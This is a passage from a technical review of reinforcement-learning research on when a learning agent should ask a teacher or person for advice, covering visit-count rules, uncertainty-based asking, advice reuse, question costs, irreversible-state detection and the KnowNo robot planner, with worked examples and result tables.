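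Torrey and Taylor's 2012 experiments support the same conclusion. Teachers that compared their own experience with the learner's gave much less advice in Clouse's maze, and in Mountain Car their learners also did significantly better than those whose teachers advised with equal probability everywhere. State importance would be little use in a maze where every move has a reward of -1. The action values in any cell differ by at most 2, so a trained teacher would have almost no reason to advise in one cell rather than another, however little the learner knew about some of them.

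## Replacing value gaps with measures of experience, 2017 to 2022

The value range can mislead while an agent is still learning. In 2017, da Silva and colleagues attributed this to the random order in which agents explore, which makes action values vary widely until the policy settles. Suppose an attacker in a soccer game starts with all its action values at zero and takes a shot. With α = 0.1, a lucky goal with a reward of 1 raises the value of shooting to 0.1, while a catch by the goalkeeper with a reward of −1 lowers it to −0.1. The range is 0.1 either way, and after a single shot it reflects little besides luck. So da Silva and colleagues had the learner decide whether to ask for advice based on how often it had visited the state.

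### Counting visits

A learner that has visited a state n times asks for advice there with probability

(1 + v)^(−√n)

where v is a positive constant. With v = 1, the probability is 1.0 before any visits, 0.25 after four visits and 0.06 after 16. da Silva and colleagues used v = 0.5, which gives 1.0, 0.44 and 0.20.

The probability of asking falls fast enough to limit the total number of questions about any one state. A learner that returned to the same state forever would ask there about 13 times with v = 0.5, or about five times with v = 1. The confusion criterion sets no such limit when the actions are equally good.

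However, the count does not reflect which actions the learner has tried. If the learner took the same action on all of its first 100 visits to a state, it asks for advice with a probability of only 2% (with v = 0.5), even if an untried action is far better.

The teachers in this scheme are other learners. A learner sends its request to every agent within reach and takes a majority vote if several answer. Each peer answers with probability

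1 − (1 + w)^(−c)

where w is another constant and c is the peer's confidence. In one version, c is the logarithm (base 2) of the peer's own visit count. In the other, c is the square root of the count multiplied by the peer's value range. With the researchers' setting of w = 1.5 for this second version, a peer with 16 visits answers 84% of requests if its value range is 0.5, but only 31% if its range is 0.1. The range still indicates how much the choice matters, as it did for Torrey and Taylor, but an inexperienced peer's range counts for less.

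da Silva and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated robot soccer task. Three attackers learned together to score against a goalkeeper that used the strategy of the 2012 RoboCup simulation champions. The player with the ball could shoot, dribble, or pass to the nearer or farther teammate. Each attacker could receive 1,000 suggestions and give 1,000, and 1,000 is enough to guide about ten successful attacks from start to finish. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

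The researchers also tested importance advising, in which each attacker was another's fixed teacher, and a method in which agents share the full record of their successful episodes. For each method, the table shows when the share of attacks that ended in a goal differed significantly from the share when learning without advice.

| Method | All three attackers start from scratch | One attacker has trained beforehand |
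|---|---|---|
| Visit count for asking, count and value range for answering | Better from episode 1,400 | Better from about 1,300 |
| Visit count for both | Better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | Worse from 100 to 400, better after 1,750 |
| Importance advising | Worse from about 100 to 750 | Worse from 120 to about 650 |
| Sharing successful episodes | Better from 600 to 800 | Better for three short periods |

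When all three attackers started from scratch, those with importance advising used their entire budget while they were falling behind. The most successful method used less than 40% of its budget. When learners also announced their intended actions, the two visit-based methods did equally well with even less advice. Importance advising did worse because its budget lasted longer, which allowed more bad advice.

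A half-trained teacher's value range did harm on its own but was useful when combined with a measure of experience. No group in the experiment used Clouse's rule, in which the learner examines its own value range, so this is only indirect evidence against that rule. No group asked for advice at random moments either.

### When every state is new

Counting visits to states works only if states recur. The soccer agents used a coarse description of the field that grouped similar situations together. An agent that learns an Atari game from the screen typically sees four grey images of about 80 by 80 pixels, and it rarely sees the same four again. Its counts would stay near zero, so it would ask for advice at almost every step until its advice budget ran out. A neural network may also choose good actions on a screen it has never seen, because it generalises from similar ones.

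Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measured the network's uncertainty directly. Their method, Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), gives the network several output layers, called heads, that each estimate the value of every action. The heads start with different random weights and can learn from different samples of the same experience. Their estimates differ at first and move closer together during training.

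For each of the k actions, the learner computes the variance of the heads' estimates. It then averages these variances:

μ(s) = [Var Q(s, a₁) + … + Var Q(s, aₖ)] ÷ k

The learner asks when μ is above a threshold and the teacher is available. Otherwise it chooses its own action, using the average of the heads' estimates as its action values.

In the invented examples below, a network with three heads estimates the values of two actions in each state. The last column applies the earlier formula for the value of advice, assuming each head's estimates are equally likely to be true.

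| State | Estimates for A | Estimates for B | Gap between averages | μ | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled tie | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| Disputed leader | 0.9, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreed leader | 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.3, −0.2, −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a learner using the confusion criterion asks only in the settled tie, where the answer is of almost no use. With a threshold of 0.11 for μ, an RCMP learner does not ask there but asks in the other two states. Asking about the disputed leader is right, because one of the three heads ranks B above A. In the third state, the heads give different estimates of the state's value, but all of them rate A 0.6 higher than B. If the heads fairly summarize what the learner knows, the teacher's answer would not change the learner's choice. RCMP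 therefore avoids needless questions about settled ties but adds some about states with an uncertain value but a clear best action.

The first test was a grid in which the learner received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. A teacher that played perfectly could give it up to 700 suggestions, and the researchers averaged the results over 200 runs. RCMP did better than random asking and no advice, and tied with importance advising. It stopped asking before reaching the limit, while random asking and importance advising used all 700 suggestions.

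The timing of the questions may not explain all of this. Once uncertainty triggered a request in the grid, the teacher guided the learner until the episode ended. A learner can reach a distant goal more easily through an unbroken run of good moves than with scattered suggestions.

The second test was the Atari game Pong, where the learner saw only the screen. *Providing Uncertainty-Based Advice for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents (Student Abstract)* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), a two-page account of the same work, gives the budget as 10,000 suggestions. RCMP stopped asking for advice very early but began to outperform all the other methods after about 1.5 million of the three million training steps. The researchers attribute the delay to the learner's need to master a whole sequence of moves before its score improves. The graphs for the 20 runs show 60% confidence intervals,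 which support the lead less strongly than the usual 95% intervals would.

In Pong, the learner was an actor-critic whose heads estimated only the value of the current state, not of each action, so their disagreement could not show whether the choice of action was in doubt. If RCMP's advantage in Pong is real, it may have come simply from asking for advice in states whose value the learner could not yet estimate reliably.

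### What the teacher has not yet covered

A year before RCMP, *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) used random network distillation as another substitute for visit counts. This method adds two neural networks with random starting weights. The first stays fixed, while the second learns to reproduce the first one's output for each state the agent trains on. The second network's error shrinks for familiar kinds of state and stays large for unfamiliar ones, so it roughly indicates how often the agent has trained on similar states.

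İlhan and colleagues tested this on three agents that had to cover three landmarks in a 10 by 10 grid. An agent asked for advice when its error was above 10, and a peer answered only if its own error was below 3. Advice made almost no difference when the agents had trained for different lengths of time, but it helped more when each had trained on a different layout. With a budget of 5,000, the final score rose from 0.86 to 0.89 of the best possible, averaged over ten runs. Adding a check for state importance removed nearly all of the benefit.

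A learner that relies on visit counts, disagreement between heads or this first measure of novelty asks less often as it gains experience, whether or not a teacher has helped it. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) points out that this is a problem if the teacher arrives late. Suppose a learner spends its first million steps alone and settles on a poor strategy. By the time a teacher becomes available, familiar states no longer seem uncertain to the learner, so it doesn't ask for help in them.

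They also identify a delay in deep reinforcement learning. Many learners store their experience in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. A learner may receive advice in one state and meet a similar state before it has trained on the first. Its uncertainty has not yet fallen, so it asks again.

They solve this by updating the novelty measure only on advised states, immediately after each piece of advice. The learner then asks when a state is unlike those the teacher has already advised on. The learner's own experience doesn't affect the measure, so it will still consult a teacher who arrives late. In the earlier example of a state where the learner is confidently wrong, this learner would ask at least once, whereas one using the confusion criterion never would. But it also asks needlessly in states it has already mastered alone.

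İlhan and colleagues tested advice novelty in a small grid and five simplified Atari games. It performed about as well as the best existing methods under ordinary conditions, and significantly better where those methods tend to fail, such as when the teacher was absent early on.

### Reusing answers

Learners can also reuse advice they have already received. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a separate network that learns to imitate the teacher from the collected advice. The learner can then consult this network without asking the teacher again.

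An imitation of the teacher is reliable only in states similar to those the teacher advised on. The learner checks for this similarity using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off part of a network. It runs the same state through the imitation network 100 times, with different parts switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. If the variance is low, the state is probably similar to one in the training data.

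In the experiments, the learner asked at every step until it had used its budget of 10,000 suggestions, about 0.3% of its training steps. After that, it followed the imitation in only about half of its episodes, and then only when the variance was below 0.01 and in place of a random exploratory move. These limits let it keep testing its own policy. The table gives final scores averaged over three runs.

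| Game | No advice | Early advice | Early advice with reuse | Number of reuses | Reuses that matched the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

The learner reused advice seven to ten times as often as it asked for it. Even in Enduro, where the imitation was wrong nearly half the time, reuse made learning much faster, though it hardly changed the final score. Reuse could help despite these errors because the imitated moves only had to be better than the random moves they replaced.

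*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) then also used the imitation network to decide when to ask. A learner using its method, Advice Imitation and Reuse (AIR), asks for advice when the network is uncertain, which suggests that the learner cannot predict the teacher's answer. Chernova and Veloso's robots had asked for demonstrations for similar reasons, but an AIR learner also learns from rewards.

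After each round of training, AIR automatically sets its threshold to the 90th percentile of uncertainty among the advised states where the imitation correctly reproduces the teacher's answer. It also extends reuse beyond random exploratory moves, and the share of episodes that allow reuse falls from 50% to 10% over time.

They tested AIR in five Atari games with an advice budget of 25,000, or 0.5% of the training steps. To isolate the effect of the asking rule, they also tested an otherwise identical version that spent its budget at the start. AIR's final scores were 8,614 against that version's 8,083 in Seaquest and 11.8 against 11.2 in Pong, with no difference in Freeway. With only three runs of each, these results are weak evidence for AIR's asking rule. The extended reuse of advice had a much larger effect in Q*bert, raising the final score from 2,359 to 3,764.

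### Two uncertainties at once

A learner that asks for advice only when it is uncertain how to imitate the teacher can waste questions on states where it already knows what to do. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with two measures of uncertainty. The learner asks when it is uncertain about its own action values, and reuses old advice when it is certain how to imitate the teacher.

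A second value network, trained alongside the main one on the same experience and targets, is used to measure the learner's uncertainty. Only the second network uses dropout, because dropout could disrupt the main network's learning. The learner asks for advice when the variance of the second network's estimates is above the 70th percentile of recent variances.

The table gives average scores over the whole of training, from ten runs in each game. AIR and the combined method reuse advice, but the "own uncertainty" method does not.

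| Game | No advice | Early | Random | Own uncertainty | AIR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 833 | 820 | 832 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −4.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 1,232 | 874 | 1,163 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 2,762 | 3,739 | 4,006 | 4,047 |

The researchers were surprised that the combined method did not differ significantly from AIR in any game. In Pong, the two methods' imitations of the teacher predicted its actions about equally accurately, so choosing questions more carefully had not produced a better imitation.

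The methods without reuse provide a simpler test of the asking rule. In all five games, asking based on the learner's uncertainty worked about as well as spending the budget at the start. It was clearly better than random asking in Freeway and Seaquest, but clearly worse in Q*bert. In Q*bert, every form of advice lowered the average score, but the two methods with reuse finished at about 3,500 and 3,650 points, compared with 2,700 for the learner without advice.

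These results are much less favourable to uncertainty-based asking than Da Silva and colleagues' results with RCMP. The two studies measured uncertainty differently, and this one used a percentile as its threshold. A percentile adjusts to the scale of the task, but it depends only on the learner's own recent uncertainty. Even after mastering a game, a learner may have uncertainty above the 70th percentile in about 30% of states, so it can keep asking until the budget runs out. RCMP's fixed threshold allows the learner to stop asking if its value is well chosen.

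Early advising also does better in these games than its simplicity might suggest. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation* gives two reasons: early rewarding experiences help to stabilise a deep network's learning targets, and following the teacher without a break takes the learner to important states it would rarely reach alone.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of measuring uncertainty within the RCMP scheme: an ensemble of separately trained networks, dropout in an additional network, and a variance network, which estimates both the average of an action's learning targets and how widely they scatter around it. In principle, the first two measure the agent's ignorance and the third measures randomness in the environment.

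Nuttall tested them on four standard control tasks with a budget of 2,000 suggestions and 15 runs each. The table gives the total score over all evaluations during training. Higher is better, so −11,154 is the best result in Acrobot.

| Task | No advice | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 1,166 | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −15,176 | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 |
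| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 |

The variance network was significantly better than the others in the first two tasks and about as good as the ensemble in the rest. Dropout came last in every task. Nuttall did not include random or early advising, so the table does not show that any of the three measures improves on these simpler ways to time advice.

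The variance network's success is puzzling, because randomness in the environment is a poor reason to ask for advice. Part of the explanation may be that the network also detected some inexperience. Its targets depend on the learner's own estimates, so while those estimates are still changing, the targets will vary even in a task with little randomness.

The three measures led to very different patterns of asking. In Cartpole, all three learners asked when their uncertainty was above 0.3. After 30 episodes, the dropout learner had used its whole budget of 2,000 requests, the variance-network learner had asked 262 times, and the ensemble learner had asked about once. The dropout estimate rose as the learner improved and kept rising even after the learner had solved the task. A threshold that suits one measure may therefore be useless for another, even in the same task.

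To remedy this, Nuttall compared the current uncertainty with recent values and raised the required percentile when the learner's rewards improved. In Cartpole, this reduced the dropout learner's requests by a third. Its effect on scores was mixed. In Lunar Lander, the variance network's total rose from 1,967 to 3,227, while the ensemble's fell from 1,992 to 934, though both varied greatly between runs.

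Nuttall also checked whether the estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% confidence interval contains the true value 90% of the time. Nuttall approximated the true values by recording the returns from 100 episodes played from the starting state. None of the three methods was well calibrated, and most of the estimates were overconfident. In Lunar Lander, the ensemble was much better calibrated than the variance network, with an error of 1.11 compared with 5.66, and the two learners scored about the same.

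A rule that uses percentiles can work even when its uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated. If every estimate were a tenth of its proper size, the same states would still be the most uncertain, and the learner would ask for advice in the same places. The size of the estimates would matter if the learner had to weigh the expected benefit of advice against the burden of asking for it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

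The most direct recent test of learner-led advice is *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car asked for help when several prediction heads disagreed about the likely outcomes of its actions, or when the bad outcomes it predicted for its intended action varied widely. It compared each measure with a percentile of that measure's recent values.

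The second trigger responds to risk that training cannot remove, such as an unseen car at a blind junction. The learner may therefore keep asking at such places after it has learned all it can, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider appropriate caution. When the learner asked, the expert drove for a short period, and the learner then had to wait before asking again. Success rates were 5–7% higher than for the same kind of learner without advice. This gain came from the whole method, including the longer spells of expert driving, so it is weak evidence about which trigger works best.

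In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first plays some evaluation episodes, then asks the expert about the state where it is most uncertain. This suits human experts who cannot answer in the middle of a game. The expert can name several good actions and describe a wider class of situations to which they apply, so one answer can cover many states.

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a teacher that advised only in states similar to those it had trained on. Budgets equal to 10% of the training steps often left learners worse off than having no teacher, because they allowed too much advice early on. Early advising had worked well in most of the Atari experiments, but in İlhan and colleagues' studies the budgets were at most 0.5% of the training steps. Asking at every step probably works well only when the budget runs out quickly.

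*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* extends the reuse of advice by grouping similar states, but it supplies advice at a fixed frequency, so it does not test an asking rule. One of its teachers learned to control a simulated four-legged robot with an incomplete view of its surroundings. This teacher averaged about 2,500 points per episode with guidance from another teacher, but only about 1,400 without it. Scores earned while advice is available can therefore greatly overstate what a learner can do alone, which is why most of the experiments above switched advice off during evaluation.

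None of this recent work justifies changing the ranking of the uncertainty measures. In the Atari experiments, reusing advice has the strongest support, and no rule for when to ask has consistently beaten using up a small advice budget at the start. Calibration also remains a problem. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* derives uncertainty from the last layer of a neural network and treats the resulting confidence bounds as formal guarantees only if a separate test has shown them to be calibrated.

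## Putting a price on each question, 2020 to 2022

A learner with an advice budget has reason to save questions for better moments, but no reason to leave any unused. Researchers can instead subtract a penalty from the learner's reward each time it asks. The penalty is in the same units as the reward, so the learner can compare it with the value of the answer and needs no threshold on the differences between its action values.

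In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a program that learned through conversation earned 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and lost some reward for each question to reflect the teacher's limited patience. *DialFRED* (2022) trained a program to ask questions on behalf of an agent that follows spoken-style instructions. The program earned 1 for completing the task and lost 0.01 per step, 0.05 per question and 0.1 per invalid question. A valid question therefore raises the expected reward if it saves more than five steps or raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

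### When an answer repays its cost

The earlier calculation of the value of advice covers a single decision and leaves out later visits to the same state. Suppose asking a question reduces the learner's reward by 5, and the answer leads it to an action worth 2 more than its own choice. On the present visit alone, asking loses 3. But if the learner remembers the better action and returns to the state ten more times, it gains another 2 each time. Without discounting, those later visits add 20 in total, enough on their own to offset the 5 lost by asking.

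Discounting can reverse the decision. If the visits are ten steps apart and γ = 0.99, the later gains are worth 12.0 in total, so asking is still worthwhile. With γ = 0.9 they are worth only 1.1, and asking loses more reward than it gains. The answer is also worth less if the learner would soon have found the better action without help, or if it needs the same advice several times before it ranks that action first.

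Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, use similar arithmetic for a learner that must pay to see its rewards. The number of times it should pay to see the reward for action a in state s is

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI ÷ c

where VOI (value of information) is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that reward, E is the number of episodes left, c is the cost of looking, and k sets how eager the learner is. With k = 1, a gain of 2 per episode, ten episodes left and a cost of 5, the learner should look four times, spending 20 in all.

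Some rewards are not worth asking about, however uncertain they are. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward there would not help a player choose between moves.

Charging for observations also makes near-ties less worth resolving. When rewards are free to observe, comparing two almost equal actions does little harm, because taking the worse one loses little. When each observation has a cost, the learner must pay for many of them to tell such actions apart, and gains little by doing so. Krueger and colleagues note that the worst-case loss over n rounds then grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). A reliable teacher who names the better action spares the learner this long comparison.

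### Exploring, exploiting or asking

Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, adds one action to the task that lets the learner ask the teacher for advice in any state at a fixed cost. At each step, the learner can take the action it estimates to be best, try another to learn more about it, or ask for advice.

Ordinary action values are a poor guide to when to ask. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10 and asking a question reduces the reward by 1. A learner that asks and follows the advice gets 9, so once its estimates are accurate, asking always looks worse than acting. Asking is worthwhile only while the learner does not know which action is best, and a single estimate per action does not show how much the learner knows.

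Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, builds on deep Q-learning. It uses the value of information to choose between taking an ordinary action and asking for advice, and it accounts for the cost of asking.

An invented example shows why the learner should consider all three options together. Action A is worth exactly 50. The learner's belief about B's value is a normal distribution with mean 45 and standard deviation 20, and trying B once would reveal its exact value. The teacher is always right, and the learner remembers the answer. The table gives the expected total over all visits to the state, where asking the question subtracts c from the total.

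| Plan | 1 visit | 2 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 50.0 | 100.0 | 500.0 |
| Try B first, then take the better action | 45.0 | 100.7 | 546.5 |
| Ask first, then follow the answer | 55.7 − c | 111.5 − c | 557.3 − c |

For one visit, the learner should give up at most 5.7 in reward for the answer. The limit rises to 10.7 for two visits and is the same for ten, because the learner could explore instead. If it compared asking only with always taking A, it would give up as much as 57 for information it could get by trying B and losing much less reward. A question is worth more when exploration is dangerous, or when rewards are so noisy that one try reveals little.

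Vandenhof tested VOE/Q in a maze and in the Atari game Freeway. With a teacher available, it did better than the baselines and collected more reward than reinforcement learning alone. It also beat many other exploration strategies without a teacher, so some of its advantage may have come from better exploration rather than better-timed questions.

A fixed price per question also doesn't determine how much the learner should trust the answer. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) still listed as an open problem how to estimate a question's value from the learner's uncertainty and the quality and cost of the advice.

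### Learning the decision to ask

In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that setting a threshold on action values takes many experiments for each task. Their learner uses a classifier to decide in each state whether to ask the teacher for an action and carry it out, or to choose an action from its own policy. The classifier learns from the rewards that follow, as an actor-critic learns any other choice.

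This design has no explicit penalty for asking questions, so a learner could do well by asking all the time and never learn the task. To prevent this, each answer also makes the learner's policy more likely to choose the teacher's action in that state and the classifier less likely to ask there again.

This second effect can suppress questions that the learner still needs, especially if the task changes. Liu and colleagues therefore added a selector that finds states where the learner's predictions have been poor and trains the classifier to ask in them. For each state, the error is the squared difference between the predicted return and the actual one. With L as the latest average error and W as a moving average that includes it, the share of recent states to select is

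0.1 × (0.1 × L ÷ W)

rounded up to a whole number of states. The selector takes those with the largest errors. If a learner has collected 2,048 states and its average error is steady, L equals W and the selector picks 21 states. If the error suddenly rises tenfold, it picks 108. Large errors are an imperfect guide, though. In a task where returns depend heavily on luck, the predictions will often be wrong even when the learner has nothing left to learn.

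Liu and colleagues compared Ask-AC against advice at every step and against a version of Clouse's rule in which the learner asked when its highest and lowest action probabilities were close together. The tasks were landing a spacecraft, balancing poles of three lengths, and navigating four mazes, one with two rooms and three with a locked door.

The table covers learners based on PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm. It gives the steps and questions each learner needed to match the best score PPO reached without advice. Steps are shown as a percentage of those PPO needed alone, and questions as a percentage of those asked under continuous advice.

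| Task | Steps: continuous advice | Steps: threshold rule | Steps: Ask-AC | Questions: threshold rule | Questions: Ask-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 6 | 33 | 24 | 18 | 14 |
| Short pole | 49 | 53 | 47 | 9 | 5 |
| Medium pole | 49 | 59 | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Long pole | 49 | 69 | 57 | 10 | 5 |
| Two rooms | 11 | 23 | 11 | 31 | 20 |
| Door, 5 by 5 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 37 | 22 |
| Door, 6 by 6 | 33 | 78 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
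| Door, 8 by 8 | 37 | 54 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 30.9 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 10.5 |

The paper's own averages are more favourable to Ask-AC. In these averages, Ask-AC asked 11.5% as many questions as continuous advice, while the threshold rule asked 21.7% as many. Ask-AC took 20.1% of the steps, compared with 38.6% for the threshold rule and 24.4% for continuous advice. However, the Ask-AC averages combine two base algorithms, while the other methods used only PPO, and the averages for those methods do not match the paper's detailed results. On PPO alone, Ask-AC still asked fewer questions than the threshold rule in every task.

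In the largest maze, the Ask-AC learner asked in roughly 22% of its steps, compared with about 8% for the threshold learner, but it reached the target so much sooner that it asked half as many questions overall.

When Liu and colleagues tested the trained learners without a teacher, Ask-AC averaged 274 points in the spacecraft task, compared with 279 for continuous advice, 255 for the threshold rule and 264 for PPO alone. In the largest maze, the scores were 0.97, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.80, in the same order. The methods differed little or not at all in the other tasks. The researchers suggest that continuous advice sometimes slowed learning because it left the learners too little room to explore.

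The comparison does not show how much the timing of questions contributed, because no group asked at random and Ask-AC learned directly from the teacher's answers as well as from rewards.

Ask-AC worked well with an unreliable teacher. Its learners did at least as well as those without advice when the teacher was right more than 40% of the time and otherwise named a random action. The classifier can learn to stop asking for advice that does not lead to more reward. Ten human teachers also helped learners master the 6 by 6 maze, but some of the teachers lost concentration and gave wrong answers, which slightly lowered the learners' later performance. The simulation paused until each person replied, which would not be possible in a moving car.

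### Asking after a mistake that cannot be undone

If a robot knocks a peg off a table and cannot reach the floor, no action an adviser suggests will get the peg back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise such irreversible states and ask a person to reset the scene.

Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate whether the robot can still recover. When the estimated probability falls below 0.5, the robot makes some random moves to collect more examples of irreversible states, then asks for a reset. The robot also learns to avoid getting stuck, because PAINT values any action that leads to an irreversible state below any action that does not.

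When a person resets the scene, they also label the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible. They do not have to check every state, because once the robot is stuck, all later states are irreversible too. They can check the middle state, which determines the labels for half of the states, and repeat with the other half. Finding when the robot got stuck among 25,000 states takes about 15 checks.

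The table gives averages over five runs. In the maze, resets came every 500 steps whether or not the robot asked.

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | Fixed schedule | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of reach | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping over | About 750 | 8,748 |

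PAINT needed about one reset per 25,000 steps in the mug and peg tasks, while earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. A conventional learner in the peg task had a reset every 1,000 steps. In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a learner that was told at every step whether it had flipped over.

A learner using Clouse's rule would probably ask for advice here too, because a stuck robot's actions are all equally useless and the range of their values should be close to zero. The robot would need a reset instead of advice about which action to take.

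Xie and colleagues also tried asking when the overall value of the state was low, since a stuck robot can expect little reward. In the mug task, this required about half as many resets, but the robot ended up significantly worse at the task.

Near-ties were useful for deciding when to ask whether a state was reversible. In the maze, Xie and colleagues tried requesting a label only when the classifier was unsure. The robot succeeded about as often with fewer than 100 labels as it had with more than 3,000. The correct label for a given state never varied in this test, so an estimate near 0.5 meant that the classifier had more to learn.

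### Learning to ask before knowing the task

With all these methods, the learner must know something about the task to judge what an answer is worth, but it needs answers most when it knows very little.

Considering one question at a time can make the problem worse. Suppose a learner pays to see whether an action succeeds, and has seen action A succeed in six of ten tries and action B in four of nine. One more observation cannot change which action has the better record, so a learner that looks only one question ahead will not pay for it, even though four successes in a row for B would put it ahead. Krueger and colleagues point out that such a learner stops asking too early.

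Their remedy estimates how many observations it would take to change which action the learner prefers. The learner makes another observation only if the total cost of all of them is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by always choosing its current favourite. If it needs four observations at a cost of 2 each, it compares the total of 8 with that multiple. In simulations, the method never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently when the cost per observation changed from 2 to 50.

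Action advice can raise the same difficulty. In the grid example near the beginning, the learner needed two suggestions before it preferred the better move, so the first would seem to have no lasting effect if it were valued separately.

Learning whether to ask from rewards is difficult when rewards are rare. The learner is penalized for a question immediately but may not benefit until it has completed a long series of moves. It could therefore learn to avoid questions before it ever reaches the goal. Ask-AC avoids this problem by not penalizing questions, and its selector marks the largest share of states for asking in the first round of training. *DialFRED* uses reinforcement learning to refine a program that can already ask questions.

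PAINT has a related weakness. If the robot first gets stuck late in training, its classifier may have been trained on too few irreversible states to recognise one. The robot then carries on without telling the person that it needs help.

The calculation is easier for an agent that already knows the task. *Learning to Trust* (2025) lets such an agent ask questions at a cost, as one of its actions, and adjust to how reliable its adviser is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person. In one example, the agent should ask at once if a question costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The best time to ask depends on how likely the next search is to succeed, which an agent new to the task would first have to learn.

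## Asking for help after training, 2023 to 2026

During training, asking a question can be worthwhile because the answer can improve the learner's later choices. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the answer can improve only the current move. The agent should therefore ask only when it risks a mistake, such as a crash, that would be worse than having to ask.

The agent has to recognise when it needs help using value estimates it formed in training. If conditions have changed since then, it may rate a wrong action well above the others, in which case a rule that requests advice when action values are nearly equal will not trigger.

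### Robots that keep a set of plausible plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A large language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". KnowNo then prompts the model to pick the right option and uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as scores.

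KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. The designer collects N scenarios, labels the right option in each, and sorts the model's scores for those options from highest to lowest. For a target success rate p, the cut-off is the score in position (N + 1) × p, rounded up.

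For example, suppose the right options in nine scenarios scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With a target of 80%, the cut-off is the eighth-highest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.30. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places above, between or below these nine scores. In eight of those places it is at least 0.30, so KnowNo keeps the right option 80% of the time.

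The table applies this cut-off to five invented situations.

| Situation | Scores | Top-two gap | Options kept | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction | 0.85, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.77 | 1 | Acts |
| Two similar bowls | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 | Asks |
| Strong runner-up | 0.62, 0.32, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.30 | 2 | Asks |
| Weak favourite | 0.34, 0.26, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | Acts |
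| No favourite | 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | Asks |

A robot that asked whenever the gap between its top two probabilities was below 0.2 would behave differently from KnowNo in two of these situations. It would act despite the strong runner-up, and it would ask when the top option was weak. In the second case the gap rule looks more sensible, since the model assigns its top option only a 34% chance of being right. KnowNo can act there and still meet its target because the target is an average over all scenarios. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time overall might do much worse in confusing situations, as long as it does better in clear ones.

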